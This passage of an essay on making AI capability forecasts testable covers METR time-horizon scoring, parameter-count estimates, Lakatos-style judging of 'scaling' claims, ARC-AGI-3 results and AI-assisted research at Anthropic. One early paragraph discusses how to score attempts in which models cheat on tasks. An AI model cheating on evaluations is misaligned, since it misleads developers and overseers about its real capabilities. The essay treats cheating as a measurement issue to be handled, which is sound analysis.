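| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

METR considers none of these values robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks. The first two ranges both include 30 hours, so both are compatible with a true horizon below 40 hours.

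A clause that counts cheating as failure would make the result a miss. It may underrate a model that could have solved the task without cheating, but it gives developers no reason to tolerate cheating. A 40-hour threshold would still be a mistake, because the suite can't measure that high. Voiding the forecast whenever METR calls a value unreliable would hurt only the optimist, since only high values are unreliable. A better forecast would keep the threshold below 16 hours, or predict a success rate on a named set of 40-hour tasks that somebody has agreed to build.

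METR has since changed the test again. On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Forecasts for the end of 2026, such as those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, could now be scored on either the old or the new task suite, so a forecaster should name the suite. If METR retires that suite, the judge can convert the threshold using models that METR measured on both.

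### A model of unknown size

Outside estimates of the size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 include about 9.7 trillion parameters and about 1.5 trillion. Kimi K3, which has a published size of 2.8 trillion, would be much smaller than GPT-5.5 by the first estimate and nearly twice as large by the second.

Researchers can estimate a model's hidden parameter count by asking it about obscure facts, since facts take up room in a network. They plot the scores of open models against their known sizes and read off the size that matches the hidden model's score. If each tenfold increase in size adds 15 percentage points, a change in the marking rules that moves the hidden model's score by 12 points and leaves the open models' scores unchanged will multiply or divide its estimated size by more than six. Training on more text or refusing to guess can also change how many facts a model of a given size gets right.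 The largest open model before Kimi K3 had 1.6 trillion parameters, so an estimate of 9.7 trillion also requires extending the line to about six times that size.

A forecast that some model would pass 5 trillion parameters by the middle of 2026 would therefore be true on one estimate and unproven on the other. Counting only models whose developers publish the weights or let an auditor confirm the number would fix this. It would also limit the forecast to companies that disclose, so forecasts about the leading laboratories work better when they predict something outsiders can observe, such as price or performance.

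### Whether "scaling" still means the same thing

Marcus holds that training on more text alone has failed to fix false statements and bad reasoning, and that later gains came from other methods. Proponents of scaling answer that those methods, reinforcement learning and extra computation at answer time, also improve with more compute and so count as scaling. Much of this dispute would have been avoided if each forecast had defined the term. A forecaster on Marcus's side could have written, "Scaling here means more parameters and more training text. Gains that require reinforcement learning or longer answers don't count." One who considers all uses of compute to be scaling could have written that those gains do count.

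Without such a definition, readers need a way to tell a reasonable revision from an excuse. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed one. He accepted that scientists may protect a central idea by changing the assumptions around it. He counted the change as progress if the revised theory made new predictions and some of them came true, but called the theory degenerating if the change only explained away a failed prediction. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, astronomers defended Newton's theory by proposing that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They used this idea to work out where to look, and found Neptune in 1846. They also proposed an unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but never found one.

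The proponents' revision does make new predictions, including that the same model will score higher if it computes for longer before answering. OpenAI's o3 did so on the first ARC test. Astra's results only partly fit. In the Standard harness, its score rises from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum, but with no reasoning it gets 35.2%, about twice its score at low effort. The run at maximum effort also cost the least of the six, perhaps because a model that understands a game needs fewer moves. The proponents therefore have to specify whether "compute" means the amount per move or the total.

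*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, makes a riskier prediction. It estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. By then reinforcement learning should take up a sizable part of spending on compute, and a laboratory can't multiply a large budget item as quickly as a small one. This is the kind of revision Lakatos favored, because the revised theory also predicts a slowdown. A fair threshold is about 5.5-fold a year, halfway between the two rates on a logarithmic scale. If horizons still grow faster than that throughout 2027, the prediction has failed, provided that METR's new tasks are long enough to measure such growth.

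Stretching the claim further would make it almost untestable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises an investigation of Anthropic that METR published in November 2026. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the extra speed, and attributed most of it to AI helping with the research. Training compute may still account for much of the earlier pace. But if proponents now say that AI assistance is also scaling because it runs on processors, hardly any progress could count against them. They could keep the claim testable by predicting how much faster a laboratory's models will improve if it doubles the compute that its AI assistants use.

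If Marcus meant only text from the start, he may not have revised his claim. But his 2022 essay also cited a shortage of compute, as well as tasks that might never improve with scale, so readers had reason to think his doubts went further. The narrower claim fits what has happened since, but it still needs a new prediction. One candidate is that gains will stay concentrated on tasks where a program can check the answer, since reinforcement learning works best there. METR's November results are consistent with this. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff had models design evaluations for them and found none useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But many proponents of scaling also expect tasks that a program can't check to lag, for the same reason, so these results don't favour either side.

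A test that separates the effect of more text from that of reinforcement learning would compare two models trained without reinforcement learning that differ only in how much text they were trained on. Marcus could predict that ten times as much text will reduce false statements on a named set of questions by less than a fifth, and a proponent of scaling could predict a reduction of more than half. Only a developer could run this test, and developers rarely release such models.

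Sceptics who move to a harder test after a model passes the old one deserve the same scrutiny. The move is legitimate if they say beforehand what the new test will show. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize, whose founders doubted that larger language models were becoming more intelligent, predicted that AI would need more actions than people even in games it could solve. The prediction failed, as ARC Prize itself reported. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had also said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it wasn't retreating when it repeated this in September. It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation. On ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, OpenAI's last three models scored 0.4%, 7.8% and 62.7%, so a sceptic who expects the next test to remain difficult for longer should name a date before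 which no model will reach 50%.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of research task that AI can finish inside companies. He says that the time horizon at an 80% success rate in OpenAI's internal data grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR's earlier finding that models do worse on messier tasks gives him some reason to switch from benchmarks to real work. Naam also says that the gap is widening every month. If the ratio of METR's horizon to the one in OpenAI's data is smaller at the end of 2027 than it was in October 2026, he was wrong about the direction.
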